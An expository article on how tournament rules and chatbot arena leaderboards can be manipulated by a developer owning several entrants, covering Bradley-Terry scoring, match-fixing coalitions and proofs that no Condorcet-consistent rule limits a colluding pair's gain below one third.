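# Coalition manipulation of head-to-head rankings: can a developer with several models rig a bracket or an arena leaderboard?

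## How head-to-head rankings work and how one owner of several entrants could rig them

A head-to-head ranking orders competitors by the results of one-on-one contests. Chess has long had such rankings, and AI chatbots have had them since 2023. Chatbots compete on an arena, a site where a user puts a question to two anonymous models and votes for the better answer. The site's operator chooses the pairings and turns the votes into a public leaderboard. The best-known site is Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena. Its rankings matter commercially. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) points to consumers, investors and technology companies that treat them as a credible signal of quality.

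On 22 November 2026 the text leaderboard of Arena (2026) ranked 427 models on 9,241,799 votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (1,527 points), Gemini 4 Argon (1,520) and Gemini 4 Neon (1,512) held the top three places. Meta's Muse Wonder was fourth, also with 1,512, and Anthropic's Claude models filled the rest of the top ten. Such a list isn't suspicious in itself, since a company that can build one strong model can usually build several. A developer with three models on the board might simply have three chances at first place, where a developer with one model has one. It might also be able to coordinate the three so that one of them ranks higher than it deserves.

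Computer scientists studied a version of this question in sports long before anyone ranked chatbots, and most of the vocabulary comes from their work.

### Tournaments and the rules that pick a winner

Suppose four entrants, Ash, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood, each meet one another once. Ash beats Birch, Birch beats Cedar, Cedar beats Ash, and all three beat Dogwood. In tournament theory, a "tournament" is the complete record of these six results. A tournament rule is a procedure, possibly using chance, that picks a winner from the record. One such rule is "most wins, with ties broken by drawing lots", which would give Ash, Birch and Cedar a one-in-three chance each. "Ash always wins" is also a tournament rule, but it ignores the results. To exclude rules like that, Schneider, Schvartzman and Weinberg (2016), in *Condorcet-Consistent and Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules*, ask for two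 properties.

One property is Condorcet consistency. A Condorcet winner is an entrant that beats every other entrant head to head, and a rule is Condorcet-consistent if it always picks that entrant when there is one. The example has no Condorcet winner, because Ash, Birch and Cedar have each lost once. Condorcet consistency is close to essential in sport. Schneider and colleagues find it hard to imagine a successful competition in which somebody wins every match but does not win the competition.

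The other property is monotonicity. A rule is monotone if no entrant can raise its own chance of winning by losing a match on purpose.

A knockout bracket has both properties, because an entrant that beats everyone can't be eliminated and an entrant that throws a match is eliminated immediately. The most important version in the theory is the random bracket, in which the organiser places the entrants at random. The number of places must be a power of two, so byes fill any gaps. *Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules* (2019) defines a bye as a dummy team that loses to every real team. Five entrants would need eight places and therefore three byes.

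Four entrants fit exactly, and only three draws are possible:

- Ash meets Birch and Cedar meets Dogwood. Ash and Cedar reach the final, and Cedar wins it.
- Ash meets Cedar and Birch meets Dogwood. Cedar and Birch reach the final, and Birch wins it.
- Ash meets Dogwood and Birch meets Cedar. Ash and Birch reach the final, and Ash wins it.

All three draws are equally likely, so chance decides which of the top three wins the title. The bracket also uses only three of the six recorded results.

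Suppose one developer owns both Ash and Cedar, and Cedar would beat Ash in an honest match. If Cedar loses on purpose, Ash has beaten every other entrant, so it is a Condorcet winner and every Condorcet-consistent rule must choose it as the winner. Cedar's own chance of the title drops to zero, so an owner with only Cedar would never throw the match, but an owner who does not mind which of its two entrants wins loses nothing. The theory defines a coalition as a set of entrants whose only goal is that one of them wins, which describes a single developer's models fairly well. Theorists grade a rule by the limit it guarantees on what a coalition can gain from fixing its internal matches, and they write this guarantee as k-SNM-α.

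Monotonicity prevents an entrant from gaining by losing on its own, but a monotone rule can still be manipulated by two entrants working together. *How Well Can Strategyproof Tournament Rules Resist Pairwise Manipulation?* (Ding, Li and Wang, 2026) opens with two sports scandals that illustrate the difference. At the 2012 Olympics, the badminton competition began with groups of four, followed by a knockout seeded by the group results. An upset left one of the world's best teams with a low seed. Four women's doubles pairs that had already qualified then tried to lose to avoid the strongest opponents in the quarter-finals, and officials disqualified all four. The format violated monotonicity because each pair could gain from its own defeat without another pair's help.

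At the 1982 football World Cup, West Germany and Austria seemed to collude in the last match of their group. A narrow West German win would put both teams through at Algeria's expense. West Germany scored early, and neither side made much effort after that. Many fans were sure the teams had agreed on this beforehand, but there was never a formal investigation. The match fits the theory only loosely, and less well than Ash and Cedar do, because both teams wanted to advance and both did, whereas a coalition is after a single prize.

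### From votes to an arena ranking

An arena picks a new pair of models after each vote, rather than following a draw through rounds. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper by the site's founders, describes how a single battle runs. The user writes their own prompt, on any subject, and two unnamed models answer side by side. The user votes for one answer, calls a tie or says that both are bad, and can continue the conversation for several turns before deciding. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. A keyword filter removes conversations that name a model or company, because a voter who recognises the model may be voting for the brand. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes after the reveal do not count towards the ranking, and neither do votes in the mode where users choose the two models themselves.

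The obvious way to rank the models would be by the share of battles each has won. The trouble, as Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, explain, is that this ignores the strength of the opposition: a model that had met mostly weak opponents would look better than it is. Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model instead. This statistical model gives each entrant $i$ a score $\beta_i$ and makes the chance of winning depend only on the difference between two scores:

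$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta_j - \beta_i}}$$

Equal scores give each side an even chance. Of course nobody knows the scores in advance, so the operator works backwards and looks for the set of scores under which the votes it actually received would have been most likely. If $v_{ij}$ is the number of votes for $i$ over $j$, that means choosing the scores that maximise

$$\sum_{i \neq j} v_{ij} \log P(i \text{ beats } j).$$

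The fitted scores predict exactly as many wins for each model as it actually earned against the opponents it faced. A model with harder opponents therefore needs fewer wins to earn the same score. Ties count as half a win and half a loss, as Arena explained when it switched to this method in December 2023. Arena had previously used Elo, the chess rating system, which updates ratings after every game and gives recent games more weight. That makes sense for human players, whose skill changes. Most models stay fixed after release, and Arena has a record of every vote, so it can fit the scores to the whole history at once.

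The raw scores are small numbers that mean little to a reader. Arena multiplies them by 400 and adds 1,000 to bring them into the range of chess ratings, a change that it calls "purely cosmetic". On this scale the win rate follows a curve in powers of ten, the one that LMArena's *Chatbot Arena*, the site's launch post, took over from chess:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}}$$

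Here $R$ is the score in points. The two formulas agree when one unit of $\beta$ is worth about 174 points. A 400-point gap means odds of ten to one, and a 200-point gap gives the stronger side about a 76% chance of winning, according to lecture notes from the University at Buffalo. The 15-point gap between Gemini 4 Carbon and Muse Wonder in November 2026 gives the higher-rated model a chance of only 52%. Hays and colleagues noted in March 2026 that the top model beat the one in twentieth place only 58% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of about 56 points.

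Margins this thin could be due to chance. The November leaderboard had 427 models, which form about 91,000 possible pairs, so an even spread of votes would give each pair roughly 100. Each score therefore has a margin of error, which Arena prints beside it along with a "rank spread", the range in which the model's true rank might fall. In a sample run published with *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's release of its ranking code, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1,124, with a 95% interval from 1,118 to 1,131. A preview version of the same model scored 1,098, with a much wider interval from 1,082 to 1,114. A second preview was also in the top ten, so Google had three versions of one model there.

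Chiang and colleagues originally let models share a rank when their intervals overlapped. By the time Hays and colleagues wrote, Arena no longer gave tied ranks. In November, Gemini 4 Neon and Muse Wonder ranked third and fourth with the same printed score, so presumably a fraction of a point separated them.

Suppose the four entrants from earlier compete in an arena where 100 users vote on each pair, and the winner in the original record gets 60 of the votes. Ash, Birch and Cedar then get exactly equal scores, because each has the same number of wins against the same kind of opposition and the Bradley-Terry model gives each entrant a single score, which cannot represent a circle of defeats. The draw decided this tie in the bracket, while in an arena small chance differences in the votes would decide it.

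A developer can also compete for more than one top spot on an arena. Hays and colleagues assume that a developer wants first place on whichever leaderboards matter to it, such as those for all models, open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download) or models below a certain price. In November, Arena was highlighting a "Daily Driver" and an "Efficient" pick alongside the overall leader.

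### Four levers

A developer with a single model can already pay people to vote for it or tune it to the tastes of arena users. Owning several models adds four more ways to influence the contest, through match results, the list of entrants, what the public sees, and the pairings.

An owner can fix matches between its own entrants, as when Cedar helped Ash. This changes only the results inside the coalition, not the list of entrants or any result against outsiders. Nearly all the theorems about coalitions concern this kind of manipulation. On an arena, a developer could try to steer the vote when two of its own models happen to meet, for instance by having one answer badly on purpose, though a user still casts that vote.

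A developer can also enter more models, which doesn't require any dishonest matches. Tournament theory mostly takes the list of entrants as given, but on an arena the developer chooses part of that list. It can include clones, which are identical or nearly identical copies of a model entered as separate competitors. Hays and colleagues give the example of several similar checkpoints (saved states) from one training run. Each copy collects its own votes, so chance affects each copy's score separately, and the developer cares about the rank of its best copy rather than the average.

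Testing many models and showing only the best looks similar but works differently. Developers can put unreleased models on Arena under codenames. The site's policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, lets a developer test several variants before making any of them public; Arena passes the results to the developer privately and then takes the test models down. If a developer tests $N$ variants and releases whichever did best, the score that guided its choice is

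$$\hat{\beta}_{\text{best}} = \max\{\hat{\beta}_1, \hat{\beta}_2, \ldots, \hat{\beta}_N\},$$

where the hats mark estimates from a limited number of votes. Singh and colleagues call this a best-of-N strategy. Hays and colleagues separate it from entering extra models by asking what becomes public: in their setting every submission appears on the leaderboard, so the weaker copies stay in view next to the best one. Two identical copies of a model can therefore be an example of either practice, depending on whether the developer can make the lower score disappear.

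The remaining way to rig a ranking is to influence who is paired with whom. Nobody can do this in a random bracket, though Schneider and colleagues mention separate research on organisers who arrange a knockout draw so that a chosen player wins. On an arena, the operator picks every pair under its own sampling policy and sets each model's sampling rate, which Singh and colleagues define as the percentage of a day's battles that include the model. A developer does not control any of this directly, but the number of models it fields affects how many battles involve one of them, and the operator's choices determine how often those models meet each other instead of a rival.

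## Proofs about two colluding entrants: why one third is the best possible bound

Tournament theorists measure a coalition's gain in probability. Let $r_i(T)$ be the chance that a rule $r$ gives the title to entrant $i$ when the full record of results is $T$. A coalition $S$ controls only the matches between its own members, so it can turn $T$ into any record $T'$ that agrees with $T$ on all the other matches. Schneider and colleagues call a rule $k$-SNM-$\alpha$ if

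$$\sum_{i \in S} r_i(T') - \sum_{i \in S} r_i(T) \le \alpha$$

for every coalition $S$ of at most $k$ entrants and every such $T$ and $T'$. The letters stand for "strongly non-manipulable". Under a rule with $\alpha = 0$, a coalition has no reason to fix anything. At the other extreme, every rule is trivially SNM-1, because no probability can rise by more than 1. The definition covers the worst case over all records and all coalitions, so a rule with a poor $\alpha$ may still be hard to exploit in most tournaments.

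Two colluding entrants can fix only one match, the one between them. Theorists have settled this case almost completely. Larger coalitions can gain more, and more questions about them remain open.

### Fair rules and collusion-proof rules

No rule can be Condorcet-consistent and also have $\alpha = 0$ for pairs, which would be the ideal. Altman, Procaccia and Tennenholtz (2009) proved this for rules that do not use chance, in *Nonmanipulable Selections from a Tournament*. The circle of Ash, Birch and Cedar shows why, if all three also beat everybody else. The rule picks one winner, so at least two of the three do not win. If the one that won the match between those two throws it instead, the other becomes undefeated, and a Condorcet-consistent rule must choose it. Altman and colleagues concluded that any "reasonable" way of selecting a winner from a sports tournament is open to match fixing.

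Altman and Kleinberg (2010) showed in *Nonmanipulable Randomized Tournament Selections* that adding chance does not solve the problem. A designer therefore has to accept either that an undefeated entrant sometimes does not win the title or that a pair can sometimes gain by fixing a match.

Altman and colleagues gave up fairness. They asked only that every entrant should win under at least one possible record, and found that a monotone rule which no pair can exploit then exists for any number of entrants except three. With four entrants the rule is short enough to state in full, and it depends only on Ash's matches against Birch and Cedar:

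- If Ash wins both, Ash takes the title.
- If Ash loses only to Birch, Birch takes it.
- If Ash loses only to Cedar, Cedar takes it.
- If Ash loses to both, Dogwood takes it.

If Ash and Birch fix their match, the title can only move from one of them to the other or between Cedar and Dogwood, so the pair never gains. The same is true if Ash and Cedar fix theirs, and no other match affects who becomes champion. But Dogwood can become champion without winning a match, which nobody would accept in a real competition.

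Altman and Kleinberg have a more natural rule, which picks one match at random and gives the title to its winner. If both players belong to the coalition, the title stays in the coalition whatever they do, so a coalition of any size gains nothing. But an undefeated entrant wins only if the random match includes it, which has a chance of $2/n$ with $n$ entrants, or 50% for four entrants and 2% for a hundred. For fields of three to six entrants, they also computed the best chance of winning that a rule can guarantee an undefeated entrant if the rule is monotone, cannot be exploited by any pair, always names a champion and never crowns an entrant with no wins. That chance is between 47% and 67%, depending on the size of the field.

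Schneider and colleagues considered this too great a sacrifice in sport. They give the example of Utah, which won all 13 of its games in the 2008 American college football season but finished second in the national ranking because critics thought its schedule weak. Florida won the championship with one defeat. The organisers then reconsidered how they chose teams for the title game. Schneider and colleagues therefore kept Condorcet consistency as a requirement and asked how small $\alpha$ could be.

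The impossibility results also depend on how selfless the colluders are. Altman and Kleinberg also proved that several Condorcet-consistent rules resist every pair if neither member will accept a lower chance of winning for itself. Pennock, Schvartzman and Xue (2024), in *Toward Fair and Strategyproof Tournament Rules for Tournaments with Partially Transferable Utilities*, point out that collusion in sport is rarer than the impossibility results would suggest. They attribute this to friction: the winning partner may not share the prize, officials may punish a thrown match, and a defeat can hurt a team's reputation. Two models from one developer have no prize to divide, though a scandal would still hurt the developer.

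### Why no fair rule can do better than one third

The circle of Ash, Birch and Cedar also gives the lower bound on $\alpha$. Any two of the three can create a Condorcet winner by reversing their match, and that raises their joint chance to 1. If the rule limits the gain to $\alpha$, each pair must already have a joint chance of at least $1 - \alpha$:

$$r_A + r_B \ge 1 - \alpha, \qquad r_B + r_C \ge 1 - \alpha, \qquad r_C + r_A \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

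Each entrant appears in two of the three inequalities, so adding them gives $2(r_A + r_B + r_C) \ge 3(1 - \alpha)$. The three chances add up to at most 1, so $2 \ge 3(1-\alpha)$, which means $\alpha \ge 1/3$. Adding more entrants doesn't lower this bound, as long as they all lose to these three. Schneider and colleagues note that such circles occur at the highest levels of professional sport.

The same sum shows the tradeoff between fairness and resistance to collusion. If a rule guarantees an undefeated entrant only a probability $\beta$ of winning the title, each right-hand side becomes $\beta - \alpha$, and the conclusion is $\alpha \ge \beta - 2/3$. Under full Condorcet consistency ($\beta = 1$), $\alpha$ is therefore at least one third. A rule that no pair can exploit ($\alpha = 0$) can guarantee an undefeated entrant a probability of at most two thirds, which is the upper bound that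 Altman and Kleinberg found.

In the four-entrant example, the random bracket allows a gain of exactly this minimum, one third. Whoever draws Dogwood in the first round wins the title, so any two of the other three entrants have a joint chance of two thirds. Throwing a match between them raises that chance to 1.

If Cedar throws its match to Ash, the whole gain comes from one of the three draws:

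- Ash meets Cedar in the first round. Honestly, Cedar goes through and loses the final to Birch. If Cedar throws the match, Ash goes through and beats Birch.
- Cedar draws Dogwood. Ash and Cedar meet in the final, so one of them wins the title either way.
- Ash draws Dogwood. Birch knocks Cedar out before Cedar can meet Ash, and Ash wins the title anyway.

So the fix is useless in two draws for each draw in which it helps. If this ratio is at least two to one in every tournament of every size, the random bracket is as good as any Condorcet-consistent rule can be.

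### Two harmless brackets for each harmful one

Schneider and colleagues prove the general case by rearranging brackets. The field can now have any number of entrants and any results. Ash and Cedar are the colluders, and Cedar would beat Ash in an honest match. A bracket is bad if Ash and Cedar meet in it and Cedar, playing honestly, would not win the title, and good otherwise.

A throw can help only in a bad bracket, because in any other bracket either the two never meet, so there is no match to throw, or Cedar would win the title anyway. Even in a bad bracket the throw may fail, since Ash could lose later. The share of bad brackets is therefore an upper limit on the gain. If each bad bracket can be matched with two good brackets, and no good bracket is matched more than once, that share is at most a third.

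To find them, take a bad bracket and list the opponent that Cedar would face in each round if it kept winning. This list doesn't depend on Cedar's results. At least one opponent on it can beat Cedar, since Cedar doesn't win the title. Call the last such opponent the spoiler. Suppose that Ash and Cedar meet in round $h$. Then Ash, Cedar and the spoiler have each come through a separate block of $2^{h-1}$ places in the bracket.

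Swapping Ash's block with the spoiler's gives a good bracket. Cedar still wins its own block, but it then meets the spoiler and loses before it can reach Ash. In the four-entrant example, Birch is the spoiler, and the swap changes the draw from "Ash–Cedar, Birch–Dogwood" to "Birch–Cedar, Ash–Dogwood".

The swap is also reversible. In the new bracket, the first opponent who can beat Cedar must be the spoiler, and the round in which they meet must be $h$, so we can put the two blocks back. The swap therefore never turns two different bad brackets into the same good one.

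Swapping Cedar's block with the spoiler's puts the spoiler next to Ash and moves Cedar further away. If Cedar reaches Ash, it beats Ash and every later opponent, because the spoiler was the last opponent on its path that could beat it. If Cedar doesn't reach Ash, the fixed match is never played. The bracket is good in both cases. In the example, the result is "Ash–Birch, Cedar–Dogwood".

Reversing this swap is harder. Treating the first opponent on Ash's path who can beat Cedar as the spoiler can give the wrong $h$, because Ash may already have faced someone else in its own block who can also beat Cedar. One would then undo the swap in the wrong round. In an appendix, Schneider and colleagues draw two bad brackets that become identical after the plain swap, although the colluders meet in the first round of one and the second round of the other.

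Their remedy is a set of smaller swaps inside the blocks. Wherever one of Ash's early opponents could beat Cedar, that opponent and the part of the bracket it came through trade places with the opponent Cedar beat in the same round. Cedar beat everyone in its own block, so a replacement that loses to Cedar is always available. The spoiler is then the first opponent on Ash's path that can beat Cedar. The smaller swaps can also be reversed, because anyone now on Cedar's early path that can beat Cedar must have come from Ash's block.

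It remains to show that the two routes never produce the same good bracket. Schneider and colleagues argue that they cannot, because after the first swap the spoiler is between Cedar and Ash on Cedar's side, and after the second it is on Ash's side.

This last step has a gap. The spoiler depends on the bracket, and two bad brackets can have different spoilers. Take eight entrants, with these results:

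- Cedar beats Ash and Hazel.
- Ash beats Elm.
- Elm beats Cedar, Hazel and Fir.
- Fir beats Cedar, Larch and Maple.
- Maple beats Oak.

The other results don't matter. Here are two bad brackets, with a bar between the halves:

| | Bracket with Elm as spoiler | Bracket with Fir as spoiler |
|---|---|---|
| Original draw | Cedar–Ash, Maple–Oak \| Elm–Hazel, Fir–Larch | Fir–Larch, Maple–Oak \| Ash–Elm, Cedar–Hazel |
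| Swap | Ash with Elm | Cedar–Hazel with Fir–Larch, then Elm with Hazel |
| New draw | Cedar–Elm, Maple–Oak \| Ash–Hazel, Fir–Larch | Cedar–Elm, Maple–Oak \| Ash–Hazel, Fir–Larch |

The left column uses the first kind of swap and the right column uses the second, but both end in the same good bracket. The two maps as published therefore don't prove that there are two good brackets for each bad one. A later proof establishes the theorem by a different method.

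### A second proof, one round at a time

Ding and Weinberg (2021), in *Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules in the Probabilistic Setting*, consider a company that sponsors two teams in an eSports tournament and wants either of them to win the prize, which is very close to the situation of a developer with two models. They draw new pairings at random in each round instead of fixing the whole bracket at the start. This gives every entrant the same chance of winning as a random bracket does and makes the proof much easier to follow.

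The two colluders, Ash and Cedar, can gain by fixing their match only if some remaining entrant beats exactly one of them. Otherwise, they have identical records against the rest of the field, so either would do equally well after their match.

Suppose $N$ places remain, counting byes. Ash and Cedar meet in this round with a chance of $1/(N-1)$. Ding and Weinberg show that the danger disappears for good in the same round with a chance of at least $2/(N-1)$. There are three cases:

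- **Two or more entrants beat one colluder but not the other.** Say they all beat Ash but not Cedar. Ash draws one of them with a chance of at least $2/(N-1)$ and goes out. The argument is the same with the names reversed, and it makes no difference if others beat only Cedar.
- **Exactly one entrant beats one colluder but not the other.** This entrant draws Ash or Cedar with a chance of $2/(N-1)$. If it wins, only one colluder is left. If it loses, nobody is left who treats the two differently.
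- **One entrant beats only Ash and another beats only Cedar.** The danger ends if either colluder draws the entrant that beats it, because that colluder goes out. It also ends if each draws the entrant that beats its partner, because both of those entrants go out. These possibilities together have a chance of exactly $2/(N-1)$.

If none of this happens and the colluders don't meet, they play another round. In every round, they are at most half as likely to meet as to lose their opportunity, so the chance that they meet before losing it is at most one third. Since fixing a match can raise their joint chance of winning by at most 1, their gain is at most one third.

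More generally, let $b$ be an upper limit on the chance of a harmful meeting in any round, $g$ a lower limit on the chance that the danger ends, and $c$ the most that the pair can gain once it meets. The total gain is then at most

$$\frac{bc}{b+g}.$$

With $g = 2b$ and $c = 1$, the formula gives $1/3$. It also applies to other rules that eliminate entrants in stages, and a smaller $c$ gives a better bound.

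The bound of one third applies before the draw. Once the colluders know the bracket, throwing a match can gain them the entire title, as it did when Ash met Cedar in the first round. Schneider and colleagues suggest that organisers publish the bracket as late as possible, which is practical for an event such as Olympic taekwondo, held in one day at one venue. A late draw inconveniences athletes and fans and could hurt ticket sales. Schneider and colleagues also warn that heavy penalties, roughly equal to the value of an Olympic gold medal, may be needed to deter match fixing even under this best possible rule.

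### Rules that do much worse

A Copeland rule gives the title to an entrant with the most wins, with some method for breaking ties. It is much easier to rig than a bracket, even though it uses every result and a bracket ignores most of them. Schneider and colleagues describe rules of this type as by far the most common in round-robin competitions.

An odd number $n$ of entrants can be arranged in a circle so that each beats the next $(n-1)/2$ and loses to the rest. All entrants then tie on wins. However the rule breaks the tie, some pair of neighbours has a joint chance of winning of at most $2/n$, since that is the average over neighbouring pairs. If the one that won their match throws it instead, the other has one more win than anyone else and wins outright, so the pair gains at least $1 - 2/n$. For even $n$, adding an entrant that always loses to a circle of $n-1$ gives a gain of at least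 $1 - 2/(n-1)$. In a large field, a pair with almost no chance of winning can therefore guarantee a win by fixing one match.

The three rules that Altman and Kleinberg had recommended against selfish colluders also do worse than the bracket against selfless ones:

- **Top cycle rule:** find the smallest group whose members all beat everyone outside it, and pick one member at random.
- **Iterative Condorcet rule:** remove random entrants until one of those left beats all the others.
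- **Randomized voting caterpillar:** put the entrants in a random order and let the first two play, after which the winner stays on to face the next in line until the queue is empty.

One counterexample, which Schneider and colleagues call the superman-kryptonite tournament, rules out all three. Superman beats everyone except Kryptonite, which beats only Superman. The other entrants have a fixed order, and each beats all those below it. If Kryptonite deliberately loses to Superman, Superman becomes a Condorcet winner and is certain to win the title.

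If Superman and Kryptonite don't fix their match, the top cycle contains the entire field. Superman loses to Kryptonite, which loses to everyone else, so no smaller group beats everyone outside it. The pair's joint chance of winning is then $2/n$, and fixing the match raises it by $1 - 2/n$.

Under the iterative Condorcet rule, Superman usually wins if Kryptonite is removed before him and usually loses if he is removed first. The two orders are equally likely, so the pair's chance of winning is about a half, and colluding raises it by about a half. The exact gain is $\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{n(n-1)}$.

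In the caterpillar, Superman holds the floor from the moment it enters until Kryptonite turns up. It therefore loses whenever Kryptonite is behind it in the queue, which happens half the time. Kryptonite itself takes the title only if it comes last. The pair gains $\frac{1}{2} - \frac{n-2}{n(n-1)}$. (The published theorem has $n-3$ in place of $n-2$, but the proof gives $n-2$, and so do the winning chances that Altman and Kleinberg list for four entrants.)

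These formulas give the following gains. The gains for the first four rules are lower bounds on the worst case, since a different tournament might allow a larger gain. The gain for the random bracket is the exact worst case.

| Rule | 4 entrants | 8 entrants | 16 entrants | 100 entrants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most wins (Copeland) | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Top cycle | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
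| Iterative Condorcet | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Voting caterpillar | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Random bracket | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The bracket's advantage over other rules grows at first with the number of entrants, and it becomes very large compared with most-wins rules. All five rules are Condorcet-consistent and monotone, so an organiser can learn little from those two properties alone about how well a rule resists a coalition.

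### Two other rules that reach one third

Even without collusion, the random bracket can crown an entrant that is plainly inferior to another. If H beats A and everyone that A beats, A can still win the title when another entrant knocks H out early. *Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules* gives an eight-entrant example and proposes a rule that avoids the problem, Randomized King-of-the-Hill.

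In each round, if one entrant beats all the others still in the contest, it wins. Otherwise, the rule picks a remaining entrant at random, called the prince, and removes the prince and every entrant it beats. The next round starts with the entrants that are left.

The proof that a pair can gain at most a third is short. Take Ash and Cedar again, with Cedar the honest winner of their match. Consider the first prince who is one of them or who beats at least one of them. If they are the only two such entrants left, one of them wins the title in any case. Otherwise there are at least three candidates, all equally likely to be that prince:

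- An outsider removes at least one of the pair, so their match never matters.
- If Ash is the prince, an honest Cedar survives, since it beats Ash. Throwing the match can only hurt the pair.
- If Cedar is the prince, an honest result removes Ash along with it. By throwing the match, Cedar lets Ash survive.

Only the last case favours the fix, and its chance is at most one in three.

Ding and Weinberg added an even simpler rule, Randomized Death Match. It picks two remaining entrants at random, eliminates the loser of their match, and repeats until one entrant is left. With $n$ entrants left, there are $n(n-1)/2$ possible pairs, and only one is the colluding pair. By the same arguments as for the bracket, there are at least two other pairs whose match, if drawn next, would leave the colluders unable to gain by fixing theirs. These pairs are together at least twice as likely to be drawn as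 the colluding pair, so the bound is again one third.

The death match is almost the same as the voting caterpillar, where a pair can gain nearly a half, but the caterpillar keeps the last winner in for the next match, while the death match draws both players afresh. Superman can therefore no longer stay in every match until Kryptonite is drawn. Kryptonite is just as likely to face any of the other players, and loses to all of them. Ding and colleagues found in 2026 that, unlike a random bracket, the death match also limits the factor by which a pair can multiply its chance of winning.

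### When nobody knows the results in advance

So far the colluders have known who would win every match. Real competitors don't, but Schneider and colleagues show that the same bound holds under uncertainty. If chance decides the matches, each possible record has some probability. The fix changes one match in each record, and the pair gains at most $\alpha$ in each record. The pair's expected gain is an average of these gains, so it is also at most $\alpha$. This holds even if the results depend on one another, for instance because an entrant is having a good day and wins all its matches.

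The argument limits the damage but doesn't show whether uncertainty helps. The three-way circle needs matches with certain results, and Schneider and colleagues left open what happens if every match can end in an upset. Ding and Weinberg answered this for matches with independent results. If no entrant wins any match with a probability above $\frac{1}{2} + \varepsilon$, a pair can gain at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{3} + \frac{2\varepsilon^2}{3}$$

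under a random bracket or Randomized Death Match, and no Condorcet-consistent rule can promise less. At $\varepsilon = 1/2$, where results may be certain, this is $\frac{1}{6} + \frac{1}{6} = \frac{1}{3}$, the earlier bound. At $\varepsilon = 0$ every match is a coin toss and the gain is zero, because it makes no difference which of the two colluders advances.

The expression is easier to understand as a product:

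$$\frac{1}{3} \times \left(\frac{1}{2} + \varepsilon\right) \times 2\varepsilon.$$

The factor of $\frac{1}{3}$ comes, as before, from whether a harmful meeting or a harmless ending happens first. The middle factor accounts for throws that change nothing because the thrower would have lost anyway, which happens at least $\frac{1}{2} - \varepsilon$ of the time. The last factor is the most that the pair can gain by sending one member forward instead of the other. With one match left, the better member wins with probability at most $\frac{1}{2} + \varepsilon$ and the worse with probability at least $\frac{1}{2} - \varepsilon$, a difference of at most $2\varepsilon$. Further matches can't increase this difference, since whichever member goes forward must win all of them.

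Ding and Weinberg return to the circle to show that no rule does better. Suppose Ash beats Birch, Birch beats Cedar and Cedar beats Ash, each with probability $p = \frac{1}{2} + \varepsilon$, and let $q = 1 - p$ be the chance of an upset. In honest play, each of the three is undefeated with probability $pq$. Otherwise the results form a circle, in which either all the favourites win, with probability $p^3$, or all of them lose, with probability $q^3$.

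Now let Ash throw its match to Birch. Birch is undefeated with probability $p$, since it only has to beat Cedar. Cedar is undefeated with probability $pq$, and the circle of upsets has probability $q^2$. A Condorcet-consistent rule has no choice when somebody is undefeated, but it can divide the title in any way it likes when there is a circle. That freedom disappears when one adds the gains of the three possible colluding pairs, because each entrant belongs to two of them and the three chances in a circle sum to 1. The total is

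$$3p - 6pq + 2(q^2 - q^3) - 2p^3 = 2\varepsilon p.$$

At least one of the pairs must gain a third of this or more, and $\frac{2}{3}\varepsilon p$ is exactly the bound above.

The bound falls quickly as matches become more even. If the favourite never has more than a 90% chance of winning a match, a pair can gain at most 24 percentage points. With a limit of 75%, the most it can gain is 12.5 points, and with a limit of 60%, 4 points. The bound also covers a pair that waits until its match begins to decide whether to throw it. Ding and Weinberg left open whether Randomized King-of-the-Hill does equally well, because their proof relies on each entrant playing at most one match per round, and a prince plays everybody.

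## Proofs about larger coalitions and other measures of gain

The bound of one third covers only pairs. Three colluders can fix three matches among themselves, five can fix ten, and an owner with 27 entrants could fix 351. For these larger coalitions, theorists know a lower limit and have proven upper limits for a few rules, but there is a gap between the two.

### A larger circle

The lower limit comes from a larger version of the Ash, Birch and Cedar circle. For a coalition of $k$, the circle has $2k-1$ entrants, and each beats the next $k-1$ and loses to the $k-1$ before it. With $k = 3$, there are five entrants and each beats the next two.

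Now take any entrant and the $k-1$ entrants that beat it. They are $k$ neighbours on the circle. If the others all throw their matches against the one they would have beaten, it becomes a Condorcet winner and the group's joint chance rises to 1. There are $2k-1$ such groups, and each entrant belongs to $k$ of them. The entrants' chances add up to at most 1, so the groups' chances add up to at most $k$, and at least one group has an honest chance of $k/(2k-1)$ or less. That group gains at least

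$$1 - \frac{k}{2k-1} = \frac{k-1}{2k-1}.$$

This is 1/3 for a pair, 2/5 for three colluders, 4/9 for five, and 26/53 (about 0.491) for 27. It approaches one half but never reaches it. As with pairs, adding entrants that lose to everybody in the circle changes nothing.

Schneider and colleagues conjectured that some rule achieves this bound. If they had been right, a rule could have kept the gain of every coalition, however large, below one half.

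### Why the circle is not the worst case

*Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules* refutes the conjecture by turning a question about all possible rules into a question about one rule.

Suppose that some rule does limit every coalition to a gain of one half, in fields of every size. An entrant $i$ and all the entrants that beat it can together make $i$ a Condorcet winner. They must therefore have a joint chance of at least one half already. If $p_i$ is the chance of entrant $i$, then

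$$p_i + \sum_{j \text{ beats } i} p_j \ge \frac{1}{2}.$$

Copying the entrants gives a stronger condition. Replace each entrant with a group of $2z-1$ copies. Copies from different groups repeat the original results, and the copies within a group play out the circle described above. To make one copy of $i$ a Condorcet winner, a coalition now needs only $z$ of the copies of $i$, and some set of $z$ neighbours has at most $z/(2z-1)$ of the group's total chance. For large $z$ this fraction is barely more than a half. In the limit, the condition becomes

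$$\frac{1}{2}\,p_i + \sum_{j \text{ beats } i} p_j \ge \frac{1}{2} \quad \text{for every } i.$$

For each tournament, exactly one set of chances $p_i$ satisfies all these inequalities and adds up to 1, and a linear program finds it. Game theorists had found the same solution decades earlier, as the best random strategy in a game where two players each secretly name an entrant and the player whose entrant beats the other's wins. When three entrants beat each other in a circle, this game is rock-paper-scissors. The inequality for $i$ means that the strategy at least breaks even, on average, against an opponent who always names $i$.

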